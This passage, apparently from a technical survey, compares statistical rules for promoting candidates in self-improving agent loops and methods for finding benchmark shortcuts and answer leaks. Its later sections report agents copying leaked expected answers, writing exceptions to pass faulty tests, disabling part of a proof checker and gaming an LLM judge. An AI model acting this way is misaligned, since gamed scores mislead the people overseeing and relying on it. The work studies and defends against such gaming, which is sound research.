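No promotions were false under REUSE, compared with as many as 20.7% under the Elite rule. But a plain 5% test had already cut the share to about 2%. Dividing the 5% among all the candidates also eliminated false promotions, even though the proposer saw its selection scores and the rule made no allowance for adaptive dependence. The experiment therefore shows that a loop should test its candidates, but gives little evidence that adaptive dependence caused false promotions here. A proposer that can change only a few settings has fewer ways to overfit 2,000 examples than one that writes an agent's code.

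REUSE's high final gain at 2,000 examples may also come more from its search than from its error budget. Its proposer worked on a draft that the loop checked against 20,000 development examples, and the loop used the selection set only when the draft had a clear lead. In a later batch of ten runs with the same settings, the loop used the selection set about four times a run. The other methods also showed their proposers the development scores, but they used the selection set in every round to decide which candidates to promote.

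Sun and colleagues also tried a version of REUSE without the draft, which tested one candidate on the selection set every round. It made only 30 promotions in its 30 runs with 2,000 examples, compared with 97 for the main version. They don't report its final gain. A designer who copies REUSE's promotion rule but has no large development set shouldn't expect the same results.

A few exceptional runs also raised REUSE's average. With 2,000 examples, four of its 30 runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run of any other method gained more than 7.44. The remaining 26 gained about 6.5 points on average, and the later batch of ten averaged 6.4.

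A more distinctive benefit of REUSE is a lower bound on the total improvement since the start, calculated from the reused selection set. With 2,000 examples, the better of its two versions guaranteed an average gain of 3.1 points, when the true gain was 7.0. With 10,000, it guaranteed 5.3 points, when the true gain was 7.2. The bound was correct in all 60 runs. It could give a company without a separate sealed test set some evidence of progress, as long as the proposer doesn't see the bound during the search.

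### PACE

*PACE* (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation; ZayxShawn, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that requires much less evidence late in a run. Like REUSE, it considers only the questions on which the candidate and the current system differ, but it treats them as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when the candidate wins a question, and halves it when the candidate loses. It promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20.

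Eight wins in a row are enough for the stake to reach 20. If the candidate is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can check the stake after every question and stop early without weakening this guarantee.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 200 useless candidates could make ten false promotions on average. The guarantee also requires each question to be a fair bet for a candidate that is no better, and a proposer that has adapted to the questions can violate this condition. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limitations and treats the effect of reuse as something to measure, not something the theory covers.

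The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts the loop could edit. Every candidate was tested on the same 40 questions, and 120 others were used for an audit. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by 57 points on one model and 74 on another. PACE made that change and no others. A greedy rule, which accepts any candidate with a higher score, usually made it too, but 30% to 42% of its promotions were false. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE.

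Those gains are too large to show that PACE can find ordinary improvements. Its fixed bet size makes smaller gains hard to detect. In the long run, the stake shrinks unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the questions on which the systems differ. If they differ on a quarter of all questions, that is a gain of about 6.5 points. A candidate with a smaller gain can pass only through early luck, and adding questions hardly helps it. Smaller bets would make such gains easier to detect but would take longer to confirm large ones.

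### The statistical Gödel machine

Like REUSE, the method in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of even one false promotion in a whole run. The method is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Goedel Machines* presents these rewrites as globally optimal, within the limits of what can be proved. Such proofs are very hard to find for a learning system, so Wu and colleagues use statistical tests instead.

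One REUSE schedule gives the kth test an error budget of α/[k(k+1)], so the total stays below α however long the run lasts. REUSE requires the evidence in each test to be valid given everything that happened before it, rather than counting possible histories. The simplest way to ensure this is to use fresh questions.

Using fresh questions for each test is simple in theory but leaves fewer questions per test. Suppose a designer has 2,000 questions and wants to run ten tests of one candidate each, comparing systems that differ on 10% of questions. If each test uses 200 fresh questions, the tenth can detect a gain of about 9 points. If every test reuses all 2,000 under REUSE's rules and two earlier candidates have been promoted, the tenth can detect a gain of about 3.8 points, because the larger sample more than makes up for the stricter test.

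Wu and colleagues also allow repeated random draws from a fixed pool, but the result then applies only to that pool. They demonstrate this with an image classifier and a pool of 49,968 images, drawing 25,000 at random for each test. The first candidate led by 11.9 points and passed. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development images but showed no gain in the test, so the loop rejected it. Such draws would be of little use for a pool of 200 agent questions, because the designer could run all 200, and neither approach would show whether the candidate had overfitted them.

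### A comparison on language-model agents

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several promotion rules using 200 validation examples, a more typical number for an agent benchmark. They tested two language models on questions that require several documents, reading comprehension and programming. Each loop ran for 30 rounds, with five runs for each combination of model and task. They used 300 other examples to estimate which promotions were false. These are averages over the six combinations:

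| Promotion rule | Final gain | Share of promotions that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel machine, Bernstein test | 0 points | No promotions |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The two versions of the statistical Gödel machine made only three promotions between them in 60 runs. The comparison doesn't include REUSE, which uses a more efficient test for pass-or-fail questions but would have the same shortage of evidence.

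TRUST, Gao and colleagues' own method, limits the average share of promotions that are bad, not the chance of making any bad ones. Each promotion makes the next test more lenient. A language model also assesses each candidate beforehand and assigns more of the error budget to promising ones.

The formal guarantee is weak because, with the experiment's settings, it allows an average of up to 30% of promotions to be to systems that are worse by 10 points or more. The results were much better, but they don't strengthen the guarantee. The guarantee also relies on a correction for reused questions that the designer has to choose, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot find the exact value from data. REUSE avoids this guess by restricting feedback so tightly that it can count the possible histories.

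### What false promotions cost

In the forest-cover experiment, false promotions had almost no effect on the final result. Best-of-eight selection finished at 7.04 points and REUSE at 7.02, although nearly a fifth of best-of-eight's promotions were false. The worst false promotion made the system 0.89 points less accurate, but later improvements made up for the losses.

Sun and colleagues also ran REUSE with and without its test on the selection set, after weakening the development check so that more poor candidates got through. The loop made six false promotions in ten runs without the test and none with it. The final gains did not differ significantly.

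Some false promotions are harmless because the new system is exactly as good as the old one. In one set of simulations, Wu and colleagues compared their whole-run budget with a separate 5% test for each candidate. The budget reduced the share of runs with any false promotion from 3–4% to about 0.2%. At least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs whose only false promotions were changes with no effect. Runs under the stricter whole-run budget also missed more real improvements, used more evaluations and finished with a worse system.

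False promotions do more damage when there are few real improvements to find. ZayxShawn tested this by using models with noisy answers and offering no large improvement. The greedy rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. A loop may reach this situation once it has found the easy gains.

Gao and colleagues found mixed effects on real agents. The greedy rule had the highest final gain in two of their six combinations but finished 3.7 points behind TRUST in another. It was also less stable, and on programming tasks with one model, its score at some point fell an average of 8.5 points below an earlier peak.

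A company that runs its loop offline and deploys only the final system can probably tolerate some false promotions. It would do better to use a lenient rule, keep the earlier versions and check the final system on a sealed test set. If it deploys every promoted system immediately, customers experience each mistake before a later round corrects it. Each promotion may also require a review and may make the system slower or less safe in ways the score doesn't measure. A strict rule is more worthwhile in that case, provided the company has enough questions to promote anything under it.

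### When the proposer already knows the questions

REUSE's first assumption fails if the proposer was trained on the selection questions, and restricting feedback during the run cannot remove that knowledge.

Suppose the selection set has 200 questions, and the proposer remembers the answers to 30 that the current agent gets wrong. In its first candidate, it adds those answers to the prompt as helpful facts about the subject. The candidate wins all 30 and loses none, for a p-value of 2⁻³⁰, or just under one in a billion. This would pass even the strict test for round 10. The lead on the selection set is far too large to be luck, but the candidate is no better on new questions.

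The assumption also covers the starting system, so training on the questions can be a problem even if only the agent's underlying model has seen them. If the current system and the candidate use the same model, they will usually recall the same answers, and much of the effect cancels out in a paired comparison. But a new prompt might make the model recall more of them, which the evaluator would count as an improvement.

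Covertype is less vulnerable than a fixed set of public questions. Qwen2.5's training data may have included a good deal about the dataset, including which settings work well. But Sun and colleagues drew each selection set at random from a pool of 60,000 examples, and the proposer had no information about which ones they drew. The result can therefore be a fair estimate of performance on Covertype as a whole, though not on forests outside the dataset. A benchmark with only 200 public questions has no larger pool to draw from.

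The safest remedy is to write or generate the selection questions after every model involved has been trained, and never publish them. A designer who has to use older questions can write a second set in the same way and run the starting and final systems on both. A much larger gain on the old questions would suggest that the search had exploited knowledge of them. This check needs hundreds of new questions to be informative, and a designer who can write that many might do better to use them for selection.

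The sign test is also valid only if the questions are independent. If the company's 200 selection questions come from only 20 manuals, a candidate that handles one manual better may win ten related questions at once, and the test would count these as ten separate pieces of evidence. If the company has 200 manuals, drawing one question from each would avoid the problem.

Starting a second run can also break the independence. Suppose the company takes the best system from one run and starts another from it, with the same selection set and a new 5% budget. That system already depends on the selection questions through the first run's promotions, so the guarantee no longer holds. To keep it, the company has to continue the old count of rounds and promotions or write a new selection set. The guarantee also fails if an engineer uses the selection scores to adjust the proposer, because that information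 reaches the search without appearing in the history of promotions.

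## CHASE and the shortcuts that pass a held-out test

A candidate that passes REUSE's strict test would probably do better on fresh questions of the same kind. But questions from one benchmark usually share a file layout, a search tool and a way of displaying results, and a candidate can exploit them. Suppose the company's search tool always lists the current edition of a manual first because someone exported the files in that order. A candidate that opens only the first result will do better on the search, selection and sealed questions, but badly for a customer whose files are in a different order. Neither hiding the key nor writing new questions would reveal the problem, because the candidate hasn't copied an answer or fitted any particular question.

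*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution) that looks for this problem. CHASE keeps the questions the same and changes how the benchmark presents them.

### Task-specific and benchmark-wide shortcuts

A task-specific shortcut works on one question, for example by using its ID to open the right document. It doesn't help on new questions, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it. A benchmark-wide shortcut relies on a pattern that is found throughout the benchmark but isn't needed to solve the tasks.

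Researchers found the same problem in trained models long before automated loops. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes shortcut features that work well on the training set and on a test set drawn the same way, but fail on data from a different source. A model picks up such features during training, whereas a proposer can write them into a harness as explicit rules.

Zhu and colleagues' main example comes from OfficeQA, whose 246 questions ask about figures in US Treasury Bulletins. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) shows that the bulletins' layout varied over the decades, but the text versions have strong regularities. In the 697 documents, a table directly follows 95.2% of unit statements, such as "in millions of dollars". More than half of the questions mention a scale such as millions. A proposer could therefore tell the agent to take the unit from the line above the table. This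 would also help on held-out questions, because they use the same documents.

The rule would be less reliable than it looks from the 95.2% figure, which is the share of unit statements with a table below them. Only 67.6% of the tables have a unit statement directly above them.

### The gain that survives

To measure how much a harness depends on shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues compare it with the starting harness on two versions of the benchmark. One is the benchmark as released, and the other is an ideal version with the shortcuts removed. They define

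G_rel = R_rel(H) − R_rel(H₀)

G₀ = R₀(H) − R₀(H₀)

Δ = G_rel − G₀

Here H is the new harness, H₀ is the starting harness, and R_rel and R₀ are scores on the released and shortcut-free versions. G_rel is the gain on the released version, G₀ is the gain that remains on the shortcut-free version, and Δ is the difference between the two gains.

Suppose the company's original agent gets 105 of the 200 sealed questions right, and the candidate that opens only the first result gets 125. The released gain is 10 percentage points. The company then shuffles the search results, and the scores fall to 101 and 105. The surviving gain is 2 points, which is 8 points less than the released gain. Subtracting the original agent's score matters because shuffling made the questions slightly harder for both agents.

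Building the ideal version would require listing every shortcut in a real benchmark, which nobody can do. CHASE instead searches for individual changes in presentation that reduce the gain.

### One round of CHASE

CHASE adds a second language model, the Challenger, which may change only how the benchmark presents its tasks. A round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes up to three new versions of the harness. The loop rejects any that loses more than 5 points of its gain under a presentation change already in the archive. It keeps the version with the highest score on the released benchmark, and can fall back on the starting harness if every other version fails.
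2. The Challenger reads transcripts from both the new and the starting harness and suggests changes that might reduce the gain, usually eight of them. Each comes as a specification that a program can execute.
3. Automatic checks reject invalid suggestions and repeats. The loop runs at most two of the remaining suggestions and keeps the one that reduces the gain most.
4. The loop measures the loss again on other questions, because the change that looked worst in step 3 may have done so by luck.
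5. If the loss reaches a threshold (5 or 7.5 points, depending on the benchmark), the change goes into the archive and constrains every later round.

For OfficeQA, a change must pass seven checks. It must not alter the question or answer, the documents' contents, the agent's access or limits, or the scoring. It may alter only what the Challenger declared, and it must not depend on particular questions. Running it twice must give the same result, and undoing a reversible change must restore the original.

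The method needs four kinds of question set, with no question in more than one:

| Set | Purpose | OfficeQA | Syn-Ledger | FinanceBench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The proposer improves the harness, and the loop chooses among versions | 49 | 32 | 30 | 10 |
| Discovery | The Challenger looks for harmful changes | 49 | 32 | 30 | 10 |
| Confirmation | The loop checks that the loss is real | 3 × 24 | 3 × 16 | 3 × 15 | 10, reused |
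| Certification | Final scores, after the harness and archive are fixed | 76 | 208 | 45 | 21 |

The certification set is a sealed test set. The evolution set is both the search set and the selection set, so scores on it include the usual selection bias.

### What the Challenger found in OfficeQA

In the first round, the proposer instructed the agent to track units and changed the agent's searches to match any of the query's words instead of all of them. The new harness gained 8.16 points on the evolution set. The Challenger flagged that the harness might rely on the usual position of units and notes, and suggested collecting them all above the table.

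Instead, the program that Zhu and colleagues ran moved the text of each search result from its usual field to a new one labelled as table context, without moving any unit lines. In this format, the new harness scored 5.10 points below the starting harness, and 14 points below it on the 24 confirmation questions.

This harness was evidently sensitive to the format of search results, but the experiment doesn't show that it had learned to look above the table for units. Zhu and colleagues later moved the unit lines and notes as well, and scores changed by less than one point. The 95.2% figure therefore describes a shortcut that a proposer could use, but they had not observed a proposer using it.

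The archive rule may also have rejected a better harness than the one it kept. In round two, one version gained 15.31 points in the released format and 9.18 in the changed one. The loop rejected it for losing 6.12 points, just over the limit. The harness it selected in round three gained 4.08 points in the released format and nothing in the changed one. A rule that maximised the lowest gain across formats would have ranked the rejected version higher, although its lead on 49 questions could have been luck.

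### Results on the sealed questions

The main comparison is with *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a method that uses verified example solutions to diagnose failures and screens each edit before accepting it. Zhu and colleagues ran a shortened version, with three passes through the training questions instead of the original 20. The table shows each method's gain over the starting harness in percentage points:

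| Benchmark | Sealed questions × runs | HarnessEvolve: released | HarnessEvolve: changed | CHASE: released | CHASE: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger | 208 × 3 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 21 × 5 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| OfficeQA | 76 × 3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| FinanceBench | 45 × 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Syn-Ledger provides the strongest evidence. Zhu and colleagues built it themselves, so they could plant shortcuts and then remove them. Each task requires a calculation from two of twelve short ledgers. In the released version, the two useful ledgers tend to have short file names, sit in shallow folders and appear early in search results. The record the agent needs also tends to be near the top of a ledger, in a standard table format. The shortcut-free version has none of these five patterns.

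With the shortcuts removed, the CHASE harness scored 38.30% and HarnessEvolve's scored 18.27%, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 25 points. On the released version, HarnessEvolve's harness scored higher, 93.59% against 87.18%, so a designer using an ordinary held-out test would have chosen the wrong one.

CHASE also beat a method that scored 32.69% and could measure its scores on the shortcut-free version during the search. That method used an additional filter on its edits, so the archive may not explain the difference. Shortcuts that researchers plant in file names and search order may be easier to find than accidental ones.

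On the real benchmarks, the finished harnesses show little sign of relying on shortcuts. On OfficeQA, both methods' gains were larger in the changed format, because the change hurt the starting harness most. The intervals for the differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve on these 76 questions all include zero.

CHASE outscored HarnessEvolve, 30.37% to 24.07%, on a separate set of 90 OfficeQA questions about other documents. The interval for that difference, 0.37 to 12.59 points, barely excludes zero. CHASE's lead over the starting harness, which scored 27.04%, could be due to chance.

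FinanceBench is a set of questions about company filings. In the released format, the starting harness and the one from HarnessEvolve both scored 76.89%, and CHASE's scored 78.22%, a difference well within the noise. Zhu and colleagues also took the harness that CHASE had developed on OfficeQA and ran it unchanged on all 150 FinanceBench questions. It scored 73.20%, the same as the starting harness.

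The design of the comparison on the three real benchmarks also favours CHASE, because CHASE used the archived changes to choose its harness, while HarnessEvolve worked only in the released format. On OfficeQA, Zhu and colleagues tried a change that the search hadn't used, reversing the order of table columns. With that change, the CHASE harness and the starting harness both scored 67.11%.

The extra testing uses a lot of tokens. On OfficeQA, the search used 689 million, about 2.4 times as many as a method with the same kind of proposer but no Challenger.

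### How little 21 tasks can show

The SWE-Bench Pro result looks like the clearest case of a shortcut in a real benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides a repaired set of 642 programming tasks with 51 marked as hard, and CHASE used those 51. The Challenger put tags around the problem description and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. With these changes, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, while CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48.

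Each score is out of 105, from five runs of each of 21 tasks. HarnessEvolve's harness succeeded in 68 runs before the change and 64 after it, while the starting harness succeeded in 59 and then 60. The gain fell from nine runs to four, a loss of 4.76 percentage points. A single task going from five successes to none would produce the whole loss. Random variation between runs alone could give the loss a standard error of up to about 10 points.

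CHASE's harness succeeded in 71 runs both times, and its gain over the starting harness fell by one run only because the starting harness did better. In the released format, that gain is probably real, since the interval is entirely above zero, from 1.90 to 22.86 points. Its lead over HarnessEvolve's harness could be due to chance in either format.

The steps that put this change in the archive were even noisier. The change increased the harness's gain by 16 points on the ten discovery tasks but reduced it by 16 points on the ten confirmation tasks, well over the 5-point threshold. If each run had about a 50% chance of success, a change with no effect would pass that threshold roughly a third of the time. The loop also reused the same ten confirmation tasks in every round, which weakens the check further.

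A larger experiment suggests what a reliable test would need. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote code without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables or swapping the branches of a condition. They tested eight combinations of model and harness on 54 tasks from two benchmarks, running each task 20 times before the change and 20 times after. Average success fell by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in six of 16 comparisons.

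Even with 20 runs in each condition, a single task's score had to change by about 25 points to be distinguishable from chance. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the largest average drop, so results from 21 tasks could depend heavily on which tasks were included.

Mahmud and colleagues chose their changes at random, so they describe their results as lower bounds on the damage a deliberate search could do. Random changes are fairer for comparing methods because they are not aimed at any one system. A Challenger is more useful for finding the weaknesses of a particular harness.

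### Deciding what belongs to the task

Whether a lost gain is evidence of a shortcut depends on what the harness should be allowed to use. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test. Writing "Answer: C" so that the grader can read it is a reasonable adaptation, but choosing C because the correct answer is often in that position is a shortcut. Shuffling the options exposes the shortcut without affecting the adaptation.

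Other cases are less clear. Zhu and colleagues say that a harness may rely on the name and nesting of a field in a tool's output if the provider guarantees them. The change that CHASE archived for OfficeQA altered both. Losing the gain when the field moves is irrelevant to the company's customers if its search tool will always return text in the same field, but it is a useful warning if the company plans to use several search tools.

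The FinanceBench change is also debatable. It labeled every search result with an offset of −10 lines but left the text and the stated line range unchanged. An agent that believed the label might look in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues treat a gain that disappears under this label as dependent on presentation, but taking a tool's labels seriously is often sensible.

Automatic checks can confirm that the answer and documents are still there, but not that the task is still as clear. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) acknowledges this problem in tests that rename an agent's tools. In one experiment, nobody had independently checked that the new names meant the same as the old ones, so renaming a tool might have changed what it appeared to do.

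A good control is to apply the same change where the suspected shortcut can't help. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had memorised the public code in SWE-bench Verified. They renamed and rearranged the code and rewrote parts of it without changing its behaviour, and the success rate fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes didn't lower the success rate on tasks newer than the models, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, although the agents needed more steps. This suggests the changes hadn't simply made the tasks harder to solve.

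People could also check the tasks. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, their rule was that each task's instructions must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the reference solution implements it. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours applying this rule to the 200 tasks their audits had flagged, and left 43 of them unchanged. A repaired task was released only after a second engineer, who hadn't seen the original, solved it from the new instructions alone. CHASE could use a similar check on a sample of its changed tasks before adding a change to the archive.

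### What the Challenger cannot find

The Challenger can test only the kinds of change it is allowed to make. On SWE-Bench Pro, it could use two operations, separately or together. CHASE also keeps the questions and the scoring fixed, so it can't expose a harness that exploits a lenient grader or a pattern in the choice of questions. If every OfficeQA question were about a table and never about a chart, changing the format wouldn't reveal that the harness can't read charts.

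CHASE also can't detect a shortcut that the starting harness uses equally, because equal drops cancel in the calculation. This matters a great deal on Syn-Ledger, where the starting harness's score fell from 81.89% to 15.22% when Zhu and colleagues removed the shortcuts. Part of the drop may be due to the limit on opening files. An agent can read only three of the twelve ledgers in full, so any hint about where to look is very valuable. A designer who looked only at gains would still miss the drop.

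Zhu and colleagues prove that the archive can limit how much of a gain depends on shortcuts, provided some combination of the archived changes removes every shortcut. Nobody can check that condition for a real benchmark. The guarantee is also very loose for small test sets. With 76 questions and an archive containing the released format and one change, the allowance for sampling error alone is about 68 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to five points would take about 14,000 questions. Another theorem gives a condition for stopping the search, but it assumes that the Challenger finds the most damaging change its discovery data can reveal, whereas the real Challenger runs only two suggestions a round.

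Auditing the edits can catch some things that a change of presentation would miss. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tested ways of finding edits that raise the score without improving the agent, or that break rules such as limits on what the agent is authorised to do. It found such edits in real runs of several systems, often among the ancestors of the best agent. But an audit of edits starts from the original harness, so it can't show what that harness already relied on. A designer can find that out by running the original harness by itself in several formats before the loop begins and looking at its raw scores.

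## Leaks found after the fact

A designer can hide the key, limit the feedback and vary the format, and still overlook a route to the answers. The only sign of the leak may then be in the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a leak that was discovered because of a mistake in the test.

### A full stop as a fatal violation

For several months, Wahi ran loops that rewrote the prompts of agents in commercial use. Nine of the ten test suites came from legal and commercial document review, where an agent reads contract text and reports anything that breaks a policy. The tenth was about code quality. One language model diagnosed the failures, another rewrote the prompt, and the loop kept the new prompt if it passed at least as many training cases as the old one.

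One suite had 47 contract cases. In the expected answer for one of them, the case writer mistakenly marked a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an honest agent could pass at most 46 cases.

Some early runs passed all 47 cases. The agents' workspaces still contained saved results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers, and the agents used their file tools to read and copy them. When Wahi removed both the saved results and the file tools, the pass rate fell to 68.1%, or 32 cases. Five other suites had also shown 100%, and their scores without the leaked answers ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

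These gaps may overstate the cheating, because the agents lost their tools as well as the answers. Four cases timed out in the clean set-up because the prompt still included an instruction to open a reference file. All these figures come from single runs on private systems, so outsiders can't check them.

A perfect score is much weaker evidence of a leak than a pass on the impossible case. The smallest suite had nine cases, and the agent honestly passed eight of them. If it had an independent 8 in 9 chance of passing each case, it would pass all nine about 35% of the time. A pass on an impossible case is evidence of a leak however good the agent is, so such a case becomes more useful as honest scores approach 100%.

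### Planting a case on purpose

Wahi now deliberately adds one unpassable case to a suite and calls it a canary, after the security practice of planting a credential that nobody has a reason to use. If an agent passes every case, the loop promotes nothing until an audit for leaks is complete. This happened once in about fifty rounds.

To inspect a proposer's edits for leaks, the designer has to guess how the answers might leak. Wahi's loop scans each new prompt for instructions to read files or run commands. The scan led to three prompts being rejected, but it detects only familiar phrasings. *CoHARL* (2026) describes a loop whose proposer edits harness code, with a check for attempts to restore access to hidden tests. In one search, the check rejected all six proposals. *CoHARL* warns that inspecting code doesn't rule out leaks through other channels.

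*ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes one expected value in a programming task's tests so that it contradicts the task description. If the correct result is 2, the altered test expects 3, so no correct program can pass. The agent can read these tests, so a pass shows that it fitted its code to a faulty test, not that it gained access to a hidden answer key. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three recent Claude models on such tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. In every pass, the model had written an exception for the faulty test.

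If the answer key is hidden, the company in the running example could take an ordinary question whose true answer is 35 Nm and record a false answer in the key, such as 61.7 Nm, that appears in none of its manuals. An agent is very unlikely to give that answer by chance. Multiple-choice questions work less well, because a guess among four options has a one-in-four chance of matching the false answer. The company would need ten of them to reduce the chance of matching all the false answers by guessing to about one in a million.

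The evaluator should leave planted cases out of the score and the feedback, because a proposer that reads about a false failure may try to fix it. An import error in Wahi's data had a similar effect when it marked a contract that lacked required tax clauses as compliant. The agent lost credit for reporting the omission, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

A designer can also plant a tempting shortcut, such as a hidden solution file, and record whether the agent opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does it in command-line tasks. This catches an agent that looks at the answers even if it doesn't use them, but only if it takes a planted shortcut.

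### What a pass or a failure proves

If a candidate gives the false answer, 61.7 Nm, that value almost certainly leaked to it. The pass doesn't show how it got there or how many other answers leaked. The candidate may have read the key, or the proposer may have found the value by repeated guessing if it could see per-question results. A faulty evaluator can also produce a pass, for instance by counting a crash as a success. A pass therefore calls for an investigation before anyone concludes that the agent cheated.

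Failing a planted case proves much less than passing one. Suppose a candidate looks up the answers to 30 of the 200 selection questions, chosen at random. One planted case would catch it 15% of the time, five 56%, and 20 about 97%. If it looks up only the questions it finds hard, it will skip a planted case that seems easy. An agent could also recognise a planted case and fail it deliberately, although Wahi hasn't seen this happen.

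The planted case may also be faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that ImpossibleBench's own edits had broken the test files in 54 of 348 software-repair tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of another. Some of the files no longer compiled. Failing such a task is not evidence of honesty. A designer can check for this by confirming that the evaluator accepts the planted answer.

### The grader that learned fifteen examples

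Wahi also ran a loop to improve a grader, a language model that scored directories of code on a five-point scale. The loop rewrote the grader's instructions to bring its scores closer to a set of reference scores. After the loop tuned the instructions on 15 directories scored by senior engineers, the grader matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it did so on 51.9% of all 54 directories in the suite.

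These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the judge still matched the same 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Some of the drop may come from the reference scores. People scored only the original 15, and a second model scored the remaining 39. Wahi had tuned the second model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The judge may have agreed with people more often than with the second model. New human scores for some of the 39 would help separate that effect from overfitting.

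Tuning a grader is itself an improvement loop. The grader's instructions are the candidate, the human scores are the answer key, and the candidate is scored by how often the grader agrees with the humans. A proposer that sees every disagreement can overfit to the graded directories, so this loop also needs separate search, selection and sealed test sets.

The 51.9% isn't a held-out result either, because it is the best score from six versions of the instructions that Wahi compared on all 54 directories. The best version matched 28 directories and the original matched 25, a difference that could easily be luck. The winning change told the judge to give its reasons before its score, which is sensible on other grounds.

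Held-out examples don't catch every fault in a grader. In an early prototype, the proposer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing scores in the required format. The evaluation code silently recorded a 3 for every quality instead. Because 3 was close to the human average, the judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the broken judge. A constant 3 would probably have done about as well on new directories. A person found the mistake, which an evaluator that rejected unreadable output would have prevented.

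Errors in a grader do much more damage when another loop optimises for its scores. In one of Wahi's compliance loops, the proposer added wording that the judge tended to pass to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more accurate at finding violations.

### Which attempts reached the score

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, looked for cheating in completed runs. They selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones on three agent benchmarks, and three annotators reviewed each. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. The runs were not a random sample, and in some of them people had deliberately elicited exploits, so the 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat.

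Inspecting a task beforehand can show that agents could access the answers, but not whether any agent did. One task asked agents to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer, and the correct groupings were available online. One agent worked out the groupings from the records, while another downloaded them and converted them to the required format. Both agents received full marks.

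Ordinary logs record what an agent tried, but often not which files the grader received or where the final score came from. In a theorem-proving task, an agent altered some saved build files but abandoned the attempt, so the change never reached the grader. It also submitted a file that disabled part of the proof checker, which earned it full marks. Zheng and colleagues found that the original records established a link to the score for almost none of the attempts.

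BenchShield, their remedy, follows a run through setup, the agent's work, submission, grading, score collection and the release of any logs. Before the run, it traces how protected information could reach the agent or how the agent's changes could reach the grader. During the run, the evaluation system keeps its own record of events. Language models assess questions that need judgment, such as whether the agent derived an answer or copied it, but they can't change that record.

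Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs:

| Type of run | Judged clean | Route present, not used | Agent violation | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no known route | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, route present | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Known exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict. Counting the 18 cases without a verdict as failures lowers this to 84%. The test was also fairly favourable to BenchShield, because the exploits were replays of runs that the annotators had already identified.

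When cheating is rare, even a low false accusation rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose 2.4% of runs involve cheating, the rate Anthropic found by monitoring transcripts in its August study. At the error rates in the table, 1,000 runs on vulnerable tasks would produce about 20 correct accusations and 59 false ones. The false accusation rate is very uncertain because it is based on only three runs, but a loop still shouldn't discard a candidate on this verdict without a further check.

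### Do transcripts contain enough evidence?

When Zheng and colleagues also gave a language model the task, the transcript and the score, but not the evaluation system's records, it was right only 36% of the time. In Ghosh's study, by contrast, a judge reading the full record caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged five of 202 honest passes, while fixed rules applied to the host machine's records caught only 27 of the cheats.

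The kind of cheating involved probably explains much of this difference. In Ghosh's tasks, the cheat was an exception written into the submitted program, where any careful reader could see it. All 55 agents also admitted it when asked for a final report, so the judge did equally well with the report alone. Many of the BenchShield cases depended on what happened inside the grader, which the transcript didn't show.

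The model's 36% accuracy also suggests a disagreement about what counts as cheating. The model missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, so reversing its answers would have made it more accurate. Missing evidence would normally bring a detector's accuracy closer to chance, not below it. Ghosh avoided this problem by using impossible tasks, where every pass is a cheat by definition.

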